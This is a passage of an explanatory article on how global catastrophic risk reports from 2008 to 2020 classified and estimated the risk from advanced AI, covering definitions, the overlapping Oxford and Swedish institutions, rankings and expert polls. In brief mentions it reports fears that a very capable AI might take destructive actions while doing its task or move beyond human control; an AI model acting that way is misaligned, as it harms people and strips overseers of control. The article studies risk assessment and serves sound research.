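# Artificial intelligence as a long-run catastrophic risk in global risk assessments of the 2010s

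## What a global catastrophic risk is and who assessed such risks

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious harm to people all over the world. Nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and extreme climate change are the standard examples. Between 2008 and 2020, a fairly small group of researchers and institutions published reports that listed and compared such risks, including those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

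The study of global catastrophic risk was still young in the 2010s. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace secular speculation about human extinction to the late nineteenth century, but date organised research on it to the early 2000s. They describe the field's founders as largely transhumanists, people who hope that technology will take humanity beyond its biological limits. After 2009 the field drew money and recruits from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and from people who believed that the very long future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

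### Definitions

The term "global catastrophic risk" had only a loose definition at first. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used it for a risk that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or destroyed $10 billion of wealth would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region of the world escaped it. They deliberately left the threshold between those points vague. By this measure, global catastrophes have happened many times, and the editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

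*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) set a much higher threshold. It counted events or processes that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact", as quoted by the science news site ScienceAlert. The world's population was about 7.4 billion in 2016, so this meant roughly 740 million deaths, 74 times the 2008 threshold.

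Existential risk is a narrower idea. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly), and used the term only for risks that are both global and terminal. Such a disaster would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could recover. A disaster that left some people alive but unable to rebuild society would count under the definition in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017).

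The word "potential" is hard to define precisely. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether the definition should depend on lost potential or lost expected value. The two differ when a disaster leaves a slim chance of recovery, because some potential technically survives even though most of the expected value is gone.

Infinite impact comes from the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, which Dennis Pamlin of the Foundation and Stuart Armstrong, a research fellow in Oxford, wrote in 2015. It covers two outcomes: the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering without recovery. Pamlin and Armstrong did not mean infinity literally. They meant a loss so large that the usual tools of economics stop being useful, and they offered a calculation to show the scale. Suppose that humanity has 50 million years ahead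 of it, that people live for 100 years on average, and that 6 billion are alive at any time. Then

50,000,000 ÷ 100 = 500,000 generations, and 500,000 × 6 billion = 3 × 10¹⁵ future people.

At a modest $50,000 each, the lives lost would be worth $1.5 × 10²⁰, about two million times what the world economy produced in 2015. Discounting the future at any ordinary rate removes nearly all of that sum, which is why Pamlin and Armstrong thought discounting unsuitable for risks of this kind. The total depends on the assumed 50 million years, and they called it illustrative.

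They did not expect any of their twelve risks to produce an infinite impact directly. They therefore also defined an infinite threshold, a level of damage that could start a chain of events leading to the collapse of civilisation and later to an infinite impact. They tentatively set this threshold at the fairly quick death of two billion people, more than a quarter of humanity. Recorded history has no close precedent to show what would follow. The Global Priorities Project knew of no event in the last few thousand years that killed even a fifth of the world's population.

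A hypothetical pandemic in 2016 shows how far the definitions differ. It could kill 8% of humanity, about 590 million people, or 12%, about 890 million.

| Term | Test | 8% die | 12% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe (2008) | Serious worldwide damage; 10 million deaths are enough | Yes | Yes |
| Global catastrophe (2016) | About a tenth of humanity dies, or a comparable impact | Not on deaths alone | Yes |
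| Infinite threshold (2015) | Tentatively, two billion deaths | No | No |
| Infinite impact (2015) | Extinction, or collapse into great suffering without recovery | Only if civilisation never recovers | Only if civilisation never recovers |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | Only if the loss is permanent | Only if the loss is permanent |

Only the 2016 definition separates the two cases, and its phrase "comparable impact" could still include the smaller pandemic if that pandemic also wrecked governments or economies. Experts suggested the two-billion figure as a stopgap while Pamlin and Armstrong were drafting. Elsewhere in the same document, the criterion is two billion people "negatively affected", which a pandemic that killed 8% of humanity would very probably meet. Pamlin and Armstrong also expected the threshold to fall as societies became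 less resilient.

The 2015 list is shorter than a list of existential risks would be because Pamlin and Armstrong included only dangers that people could do something about. They left out nearby gamma-ray bursts, violent explosions in space that might well end human life, because no countermeasure exists.

In this literature, a risk can exist even where there was never any real chance of disaster. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb. Before the test, there was concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but the people who had to decide were not yet certain, so Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time. In the same sense, a technology that nobody has built can carry a risk today. Any probability given for such a technology is based on what somebody knows and believes, and there are no past cases to check it against.

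### The institutions and their overlap

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at the University of Oxford, directed by Bostrom. Its 2016 review listed AI safety, AI strategy and biotechnology safety among its core subjects. The Global Priorities Project, also in Oxford, wrote for policymakers, and Finland's foreign ministry paid for its 2017 report. The Global Challenges Foundation is a Swedish organisation. Pamlin and Armstrong based the 2015 report on ideas from László Szombatfalvy, the foundation's chairman at the time. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a small research group, and Seth Baum was its executive director when the 2015 report appeared.

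The cosmologist Martin Rees co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies dangers that could end or cripple human civilisation. Rees wrote the foreword to the 2008 book. He also wrote the introduction to the Swedish foundation's 2017 report, according to a notice under the title of CSER's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2017* (2017).

The World Economic Forum, best known for its yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, records in its risk reports how leading figures in politics and business perceive global risks, whereas the other bodies tried to assess the risks themselves. It had published these reports for a decade when the eleventh edition, the *Global Risks Report 2016*, appeared.

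Outside the Forum, the same people turn up again and again. The credits of the 2015 report make this easy to check:

- Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, and so the entry on AI.
- Bostrom opened the way for the Foundation to work with the institute.
- Baum helped to develop the method for choosing the risks and led the review of the literature.
- Of the 23 further advisers whom Pamlin and Armstrong thanked by name, seven held posts or visiting positions at the Future of Humanity Institute. One of the seven, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was at the same time executive director of the Cambridge centre. Another adviser came from Baum's institute.

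BioEdge, a bioethics news site, described the 2016 report as a joint project of the Foundation, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. Four of its five authors came from the Global Priorities Project. The fifth, Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute, had been an adviser in 2015. All five then wrote the Global Priorities Project's 2017 report with one new colleague, and thanked Armstrong, Baum and Ó hÉigeartaigh for comments.

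These works had ideas as well as people in common. In 2002 Bostrom argued that humanity cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Pamlin and Armstrong made the same argument in nearly the same words in 2015, and acknowledged that Bostrom's concept of existential risk had partly inspired their own category.

The field was tiny. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, counted seven organisations with an explicit focus on reducing global catastrophic risks in general. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, each had a budget of about $1.1 million a year. The 2015 report also drew on people outside the field. Its advisers included specialists in climate policy, nuclear weapons and infectious disease, and its preparation included a workshop at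 the Future of Humanity Institute on 14 January 2014 and another the next day at the London office of the reinsurer Munich Re, with people from finance. The workshop participants removed no risks from the report's list and added one, the collapse of the global economic or political system.

The 2015, 2016 and 2017 reports all name AI as a danger, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be, because they come close to recording one research community's view three times.

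### What AI meant in 2015 and 2016

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought. Neither existed when the main assessments appeared. The assessments covered systems that their writers expected others to build later. Rees mentioned superintelligent machines only briefly in his 2008 foreword, and asked readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction.

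The AI of the time was narrow, in that each system did one kind of task. Commercial programs labelled photographs, transcribed speech and translated text, though their translations were still rather clumsy. In February 2015 DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before, published a program that learned to play dozens of old Atari video games from the screen image and the score, though it had to learn each game separately. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Many experts had expected it to take another decade for a computer to play that well. No system of those years could hold a long conversation on a subject the user chose, or write a substantial computer program from a description in plain English.

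### The assessments in order of date

- July 2008: an informal poll of participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote up.
- 2008: *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited.
- February 2015: *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, from the Global Challenges Foundation.
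- 2016: *Global Risks Report 2016*, from the World Economic Forum.
- 2016: *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues.
- 2017: *Global Risks Report 2017*, from the World Economic Forum.
- 2017: *Existential Risk*, from the Global Priorities Project.
- 2017: *Global Catastrophic Risks 2017*, from the Global Challenges Foundation.
- 2018: the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018).
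- 2020: *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020), again from the Foundation.

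## How the reports classified AI: an emerging risk of the longer run

Between 2014 and 2020, these assessments usually grouped AI with biotechnology and other technologies still under development, and predicted that the danger would grow over decades. However, they used "emerging" risk in different senses, and their discussions of the long run mixed several ideas.

### Emerging technologies in 2014

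In 2014 the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser devoted an annual report to innovation and risk, with a volume of evidence from outside contributors. In one chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, the Oxford researchers Beckstead and Ord (2014) divided existential risks into natural ones, such as asteroid impacts, and anthropogenic ones, which people cause. They concentrated on the anthropogenic risks because they thought them much more probable.

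Their argument starts from how long humans have survived. Suppose that natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping out humanity in any given century. Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and the chance of surviving all of them would be

(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%.

Since humans did survive, the true risk is probably lower. Beckstead and Ord repeated the calculation for Homo erectus, which lasted about 18,000 centuries, using an extinction risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. They put the chance of survival below 2% in both cases. For Homo erectus it is about 2.7%, but this hardly weakens the argument. The argument assumes that natural hazards have stayed roughly constant.

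Technological dangers have no such record. Nuclear weapons had existed for 69 years in 2014, and President Kennedy had estimated the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Beckstead and Ord expected several new technologies to pose equal or greater risks in the coming decades. They discussed engineered pathogens first and AI second, and a case study accompanying their chapter covered geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate.

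They distinguished narrow AI systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, from general AI, which existed only in "very primitive forms". Their two pieces of evidence about its future supported different conclusions.

In a 2012 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the most-cited AI researchers when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. In 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had convened a meeting of about twenty leading researchers. A sub-group was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in ability that would follow if AI became good at improving AI. It also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and wanted researchers to reassure the public.

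Beckstead and Ord were wary of both. They noted that researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society, and that the 2009 group had given no reasons for its scepticism. They concluded that nobody could rule out a genuine risk, and asked the government to include long-term AI risks in its horizon scanning, the routine search for distant threats. This modest case for including AI in the chapter rested on disagreement among experts and the enormous possible harm. The government published the chapter as evidence and stated that the contributors' views were not official policy.

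Both researchers also helped to write *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a policy brief that the Future of Humanity Institute published in September 2014. The brief focused on synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and organisms), geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence. Distributed manufacturing means making goods without central factories. People had already used 3D printers to make working guns at home, and the brief's extreme case was a household machine that could build almost anything atom by atom.

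All four risks were unprecedented. Each might kill hundreds of millions of people or more, and its probability could not be estimated from past frequencies. The brief compared this with the situation before the first nuclear weapons.

They considered many of the risks too poorly understood, and some "too far off", for policies aimed at a specific outcome. But they also thought technology could move very fast, noting that the bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Einstein's letter of warning to President Roosevelt. They therefore proposed measures that would be useful whichever danger came first, such as more research, entries in national risk registers and a government contact to whom scientists could report safety concerns anonymously.

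Even the dates were imprecise. The brief puts the 2012 survey's 10% point "within two decades", eight to ten years later than the 2024 date in Beckstead and Ord's chapter.

The two texts open with nearly the same sentence about AI, that rapid advances could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. The most prominent danger in 2014 was therefore a state using AI to dominate others. The brief discusses accidents after this and raises the concern that a very capable system might take destructive actions while completing its task.

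### The twelve risks of 2015

Pamlin and Armstrong cast their net wider than new technology. They started from the review of the literature that Seth Baum led, which gave them a stock of dangers that earlier writers had named. They narrowed the stock down and discussed the result at the workshops in Oxford and London. A danger could drop out on any of three grounds:

- Its impact was too limited. Tsunamis and chemical pollution do great harm, but Pamlin and Armstrong did not think that they could bring about an infinite impact.
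- People had no effective countermeasure, as with nearby gamma-ray bursts.
- Another entry already covered it. Population growth matters mainly because it worsens climate change and damage to ecosystems, so it did not get an entry of its own.

Given the second ground, keeping AI on the list implied that people could do something about a technology that did not yet exist. The Global Challenges Foundation traced assessments of this kind back to an earlier example of such foresight, the Manhattan Project's LA-602, which studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. LA-602 concluded that it would not, but still recommended further work.

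The twelve risks fell into four categories.

| Category | What the risks have in common | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Present-day societies and economies already create or spread the danger | Extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic, global system collapse |
| Exogenic | People cannot change the underlying hazard much, but can reduce the damage | Major asteroid impact, supervolcano |
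| Emerging | The danger comes from technology that is still developing | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI, unknown consequences |
| Global policy | The danger comes from how the world governs itself | Future bad global governance |

The categories sorted risks by origin and did not rank them, so an emerging risk was not necessarily a small one. AI shared its category with "unknown consequences", which stood for harm from technologies or combinations of technologies that nobody had yet foreseen.

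The Afflictor blog post *Human Redundancy May Follow The Creation Of Copyable Human Capital* reproduces several notes on AI from the emerging-risks part of the document. According to one note, AI would be very difficult to regulate effectively without knowing what form it would take. Another concerns cooperation between countries. If many groups built AI and extra intelligence brought diminishing returns, global coordination would clearly help. If the first group to succeed gained a large lead, that group's decisions would matter more than international relations. Military research might produce AI built for war, but possibly with more safeguards than other designs.

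Pamlin and Armstrong also thought expert opinion on when anyone would build human-level AI was very unreliable, and stressed that the technology might come much sooner or much later than people expected. They used "emerging" to describe technology that was immature but not necessarily distant.

### The ranking of 2016

In the following year's assessment, the first in a series called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tried to show how risks relate to one another and who should deal with them, as well as how likely they are. They sorted the risks in two ways, and AI's position depends on both.

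One division was between ongoing and emerging risks. *Natural Pandemics, Extreme Warfare* (2016), a story from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a report's definitions of the two. Ongoing risks could occur in any given year. Emerging risks might be very unlikely in 2016, but the report's authors expected them to become considerably more likely over the next few decades. The most significant ongoing risks were natural pandemics and nuclear war, and the most significant emerging risks were catastrophic climate change and the dangers of new technology.

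Pamlin and Armstrong classified climate change as a current risk in 2015 because emissions were already warming the planet. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues later classified it as an emerging risk because they looked at when the worst outcome could arrive. That outcome was the small chance of warming above 6°C, which would take most of a century and would leave the planet "dramatically less habitable", as International Business Times quoted them. "Emerging" had therefore come to describe a risk whose probability rises over time, whether or not the underlying technology was new. AI fit both this definition and the earlier one based on new technology.

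The report also grouped the risks by likelihood over the next five years. According to ScienceAlert, the top group was a natural pandemic, a deliberately engineered pandemic and nuclear war. Catastrophic climate change, catastrophic disruption from AI and a failure of geoengineering were also serious, but less likely within five years. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and unknown risks were in a lower group.

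An engineered pandemic therefore appeared among the most likely dangers of the next five years, although it was an emerging risk. AI and engineered pathogens, which most of these writers discuss together, ended up in different tiers. The state of the two technologies in 2016 explains much of the gap. Barthélémy (2016), in *Petite liste des catastrophes auxquelles vous avez pour le moment échappé*, a post on a blog hosted by *Le Monde*, described the biological dangers in terms of tools that already existed. A hostile group could have started from CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and the smallpox genome, which researchers had sequenced years earlier, and few people were still immune to the virus. Nobody in 2016 had a general AI to misuse, so Barthélémy could only mention the unknowns of handing more and more tasks to machines.

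The best-known sentence in the 2016 assessment makes the same distinction: biotechnology could make possible pathogens far more damaging than natural ones, while "in the longer run, artificial intelligence could cause massive disruption". Symons quotes the sentence in full in *Existential risk #1*, an article on BioEdge.

The qualification about time applies only to AI. The harm from AI is also less definite. "Massive disruption" could mean anything from mass unemployment to the end of organised society, whereas "pathogens" names a cause of death whose spread a reader can picture. The heading in the ranking was stronger because it called the disruption catastrophic, a word for which the assessment had set a very high threshold. The short sentence doesn't indicate how AI would reach that threshold.

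Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the report, grouped the risks slightly differently in an article for HuffPost. He listed nuclear war among the most significant threats of the near future, followed by pandemics, and described extreme climate change as a concern "in a longer time-frame". He put geoengineering, synthetic biology and AI, which the ranking had split up, in a separate category of risks that were especially hard to deal with because they had no precedent. Farquhar wanted policymakers to work closely with researchers and to prepare "planned adaptive risk regulation", meaning rules designed from the start to be revised as knowledge improves.

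The tiers place AI below nuclear war over five years, but do not show whether the gap is a factor of two or of a thousand. Some journalists thought that even the lower tier was too high. The writer at Gizmodo Australia judged the AI risk "probably overstated within the five-year time frame", but still worth worrying about. In *The Atlantic*, the article *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016) described engineered pandemics, geoengineering and AI as mostly hypothetical, which is hard to reconcile with placing engineered pandemics in the top tier.

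Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treated their list as provisional. They pointed out that nobody in the early twentieth century could have predicted nuclear weapons or the risks of biotechnology, and that the leading dangers of the future might be just as impossible to foresee in 2016.

### AI's place from 2017 to 2020

The Global Priorities Project's report on diplomacy and existential risk followed in 2017. Its overview listed AI fourth, after nuclear war, extreme climate change with geoengineering, and engineered pandemics, and before global totalitarianism, natural processes and unknown dangers. The treatment was brief, with the entries on engineered pandemics, AI and totalitarianism all beginning on the same page.

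AI was even less visible in the parts that busy readers would see. Near the start of its executive summary, the Global Priorities Project named nuclear war and engineered pandemics, then referred to "other catastrophes resulting from emerging technologies". The University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, which announced the launch at the Finnish embassy in London, named pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as three of the most pressing risks. None of the report's three recommendations to diplomats was specifically about AI. The authors called for rules on geoengineering research, international planning for severe engineered pandemics, and more international attention to existential risk in general.

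A group can think a risk is very important and still have no action to propose to diplomats yet. The 2014 brief took roughly this position, judging some technologies too far off for specific policies.

The annual series from Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation arranged its risks differently. The main part of the 2017 edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2017*, covered climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes. The edition closed with three articles by scientists on the latest research into climate tipping points, the risk of nuclear war, and AI. The AI article is probably the one listed in the foundation's *Library* as *Recent Progress in AI and Efforts to Ensure its Safety*. Its placement is little evidence of how urgent the editors thought AI was. A separate article on current research is an odd place for a remote danger, but nuclear war was also covered in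 one.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* devoted a chapter to AI, directly before the one on unknown risks. The contributors included Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from powerful technology, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies the governance of AI. The credits of *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* opened with specialists in nuclear weapons, disarmament, international relations, ecosystems and infectious disease, and none of the first six people named was an AI specialist.

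The reports thus continued to cover AI from 2014 onwards, but its prominence varied with each document's purpose rather than rising steadily. AI was more prominent in documents about new technology than in those meant to give governments immediate actions to take.

### Three meanings of "long-run"

A danger can count as long-run because it is far off in time, because it is unlikely in any one year, or because its effects would last. A large asteroid, unlike a technology that has not been invented, could strike next year, but the chance is tiny. Barthélémy puts it at 1 in 1,250 per century, or about 1 in 125,000 per year.

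Two invented dangers show why the difference matters for a ranking like that of 2016. A volcano has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic eruption every year. A machine that nobody can build for the next 25 years will then bring a 0.2% chance of catastrophe every year. Over fifty years the totals are the same:

- Volcano: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%
- Machine: 1 − 0.998²⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Over the next five years, though, the volcano has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the machine has none, so a five-year ranking would put the volcano first and leave out the machine. AI's low position in 2016 therefore does not show that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered it a minor risk over the century.

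When speaking to journalists, Farquhar tended to conflate distance in time with low probability. IFLScience quotes a remark about dangers "on the horizon" that "probably won't happen in any one year but could happen". "On the horizon" suggests distance in time, but the rest of the remark is about low odds. In a comment to *The Atlantic* that Symons repeats, Farquhar expected none of the listed events in any ten-year period. Since low annual odds applied to the whole list, including nuclear war, they cannot be what set AI apart, and "in the longer run" in the 2016 sentence must refer to time.

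Most of the twelve risks in Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report were far more likely to do partial damage than to end humanity. Extremely intelligent AI was an exception, which they judged more likely to cause extinction than some lesser harm. They added that such a powerful system, if safe, could help against most of the other risks on the list.

Damage can also last because people cannot undo a decision. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called this lock-in in the case study accompanying Beckstead and Ord's chapter. Their example was a programme that cools the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If it stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming might return all at once, so later generations would have to keep spraying. They saw an important difference between geoengineering and other dangerous technologies, which was that countries could decline to use geoengineering, at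 least for a time, while short-term benefits and commercial pressure would push the others forward. They thought the task in those cases was to steer development rather than to decide whether it should happen.

A disaster with permanent effects could begin next year, but readers could easily miss that if they took "long-run" to mean "for later."

### The timing in late 2026

The five years covered by the 2016 ranking ended in 2021, so parts of the claim about time can now be checked. There was a natural pandemic, Covid-19, which the World Health Organization estimated caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. That was a global catastrophe by the 2008 definition, but it killed about 0.2% of humanity, far short of the 10% that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues required. There was no nuclear war or AI catastrophe. The order of the ranking looks sensible in hindsight, but five years without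 any of the listed catastrophes is weak evidence for any ranking of unlikely events.

The technology came sooner than "the longer run" suggests. Beckstead and Ord were right to call general AI very primitive in 2014, but that description no longer fits. ChatGPT, which brought conversational AI to a mass public, appeared in November 2022, a little over six years after the 2016 assessment. As of December 2026, a single system can converse on almost any subject, write substantial programs and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

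It is harder to say whether the machine described in the 2012 survey has arrived, because the survey asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions, and many professions include physical work that software cannot do alone. The median researcher gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. None existed by 2024, which was the most likely result if the forecast was sound, and 2050 is still 24 years away. On intellectual work, however, the machines of 2026 are much closer to the survey's definition than a reader of the 2016 sentence would have expected.

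Pamlin and Armstrong's refusal to trust any date has held up best. The 2014 brief's warning about sudden progress has also held up well, better than its remark that some risks were too far off for specific policies.

Capable AI has arrived, but whether or when a catastrophe will follow remains uncertain. No AI disaster so far has come close to killing a tenth of humanity. Under the 2016 definition, AI may still be a risk that is unlikely this year and will be more likely later. But AI no longer has anything like the 25 empty years in the invented example, because general-purpose systems already exist and people use them every day.

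## Where the probabilities came from and what they measured

Astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits. No such records existed for AI, so estimates of its risk came from expert elicitation, which means asking informed people for their judgement where frequencies and models are lacking. The AI figure in the 2015 report comes largely from a questionnaire circulated at a conference in Oxford in 2008.

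### The Oxford poll of 2008

In the informal poll at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference (17–20 July 2008), participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median, or middle, answer to each question in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
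|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
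| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI is the only danger in the table with the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction. The median for nuclear war fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 1% for extinction, presumably because most respondents expected survivors. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would be able to kill everyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers as grey dots but did not state how many people replied. A median of 5% from 15 people deserves less confidence than the same median from 150. They also did not break the answers down by profession, so the AI row may include few answers from people who worked on AI.

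They told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", and gave several reasons. One was that they had left out blank answers, although some people may have skipped a question because they thought the chance was zero. Leaving out such answers can raise the median considerably. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median is 5%. If two others left the question blank and meant zero, the median of all seven is 2%.

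They also suspected cognitive biases. People tend to give a category a higher total probability when it is split into named parts (unpacking bias). They also judge events more likely when examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). Optimism and pessimism would have affected the answers too.

The list was deliberately incomplete. Respondents suggested other dangers, including a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroid impacts and risks from physics research. Some wanted governments to avoid funding technologies such as AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure these technologies ended up in the right hands.

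### Why the rows do not add up to 19%

Suppose that the eight listed dangers were independent of one another. Humanity would survive all of them with a probability equal to the product of the separate chances of survival, so the risk of extinction would be

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 16.4%.

The respondents' median for extinction from any cause was 19%, which is higher than the listed risks combined. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the overall figure also covered dangers that were not listed, and a further risk of about 3% from those would account for the difference.

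But some of the rows overlap. "All wars" includes nuclear wars, so the calculation counts nuclear war twice. Without the separate nuclear row, the total drops to 15.6%. A war fought with nanotechnology weapons would also belong in two rows. Removing the nanotechnology weapons row as well lowers the total to 11.1%.

More fundamentally, the medians for separate dangers need not add up to the median for total risk. Suppose three respondents each give 30% to a different one of three dangers and zero to the other two. The median for every danger is then zero, because two of the three respondents gave it zero, yet all three put the total risk at 30%. Dividing 5 by 19 therefore does not show that the conference attributed about a quarter of the risk of extinction to AI.

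### How Pamlin and Armstrong assembled the figures of 2015

While preparing the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report, Pamlin and Armstrong found that people interested in these dangers asked about probability more often than about anything else. They suspected the lack of numbers was one reason so few people took an interest. So they collected the best estimates they could find and added explanations. They expected later research to change some of the estimates by orders of magnitude.

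The estimates cover the next 100 years, except the one for climate change, which covers 200 because of the long delay between emissions and their effects. A century was chosen over a single year because small annual risks accumulate. A 1% chance each year becomes a 63.4% chance over a century.

| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% |
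| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | No estimate |
| Global system collapse | No estimate | No estimate |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Future bad global governance | No estimate | No estimate |

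These numbers look alike on the page but have very different origins. Pamlin and Armstrong therefore rated the evidence behind each one on three scales:

- **Understanding of the sequence.** How much of the chain of events from today to an infinite impact does anybody understand? The scale runs from none of it to all of it.
- **Availability of data.** How much of the data needed to assess each step exists?
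- **Kind of estimate.** The lowest level is no estimate at all, followed by experts' best guesses, calculations with large uncertainty and calculations with small uncertainty.

There was relatively good evidence for estimating the risk from asteroids, because impacts have happened before and NASA publishes the odds that particular objects will hit the Earth. People knew least about the risk from AI. Even those who thought AI possible could not describe a working one in detail, let alone the steps from 2015 to a disaster, and nobody could simulate a simple version to obtain data. Pamlin and Armstrong called the AI numbers "guesstimates by interested experts" and added that the small group who produced them included many people "with a passion for AI".

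The endnote for the AI figure cites the 2008 poll and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel on the probability of friendly and unfriendly AI, along with readers' comments on the post. The entry on unknown consequences has an even thinner basis, since it cites only the 2008 poll, which had produced no median for unknown dangers.

Pamlin and Armstrong also listed the poll among their sources for nanotechnology, but they did not copy its figure. The poll put the chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons alone at 5%, while their own estimate for infinite impact was 0.01%, five hundred times lower. They had several other publications to draw on for nanotechnology but almost nothing else for AI, where their estimate was broadly similar to the poll's.

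### What "0 to 10%" means

The two AI figures are identical because Pamlin and Armstrong thought a lesser disaster from AI was unlikely. They expected that a system powerful enough to pass the infinite threshold would very quickly move beyond human control. The poll's medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were also equal, which fits this assumption.

Pamlin and Armstrong committed themselves to very little with this range. Its lower end is zero, which allows for AI being no threat at all. At its upper end, AI would be a hundred times more likely to cause an infinite impact than the next entry down, unknown consequences. The midpoint happens to match the 2008 figure of 5%, but they did not claim that 5% was more likely than 1% or 9%, and they gave no level of confidence that the true probability lay inside the range.

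*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), a working paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, includes a climate estimate numerically close to the AI range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called it "very unlikely", which it defines as a probability between 0 and 10%, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than 6°C. That estimate was based on a century of research, while the AI range came from a questionnaire and a comment thread.

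Rowe and Beard argue that people misread ranges of this kind in two ways. Policymakers and journalists often treat the midpoint or one end of a range as the prediction. Others see a wide range, conclude that nobody knows anything, and ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard think a high upper end should attract attention, particularly if it stays high as evidence accumulates. This argument is good when applied to climate change, but it was weaker for AI in 2015, because there had been little research that could have lowered the upper end.

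Armstrong's own estimate was higher than the range he helped to publish in 2015. Aird (2020), a database of existential risk estimates, lists a 2014 interview in which Armstrong put humanity's chance of not surviving AI at between a third and a half, and said that the number fluctuated a lot. Those figures may assume that somebody builds a superintelligent AI, whereas the 2015 range also had to allow for the chance that nobody would.

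### Surveys of AI researchers

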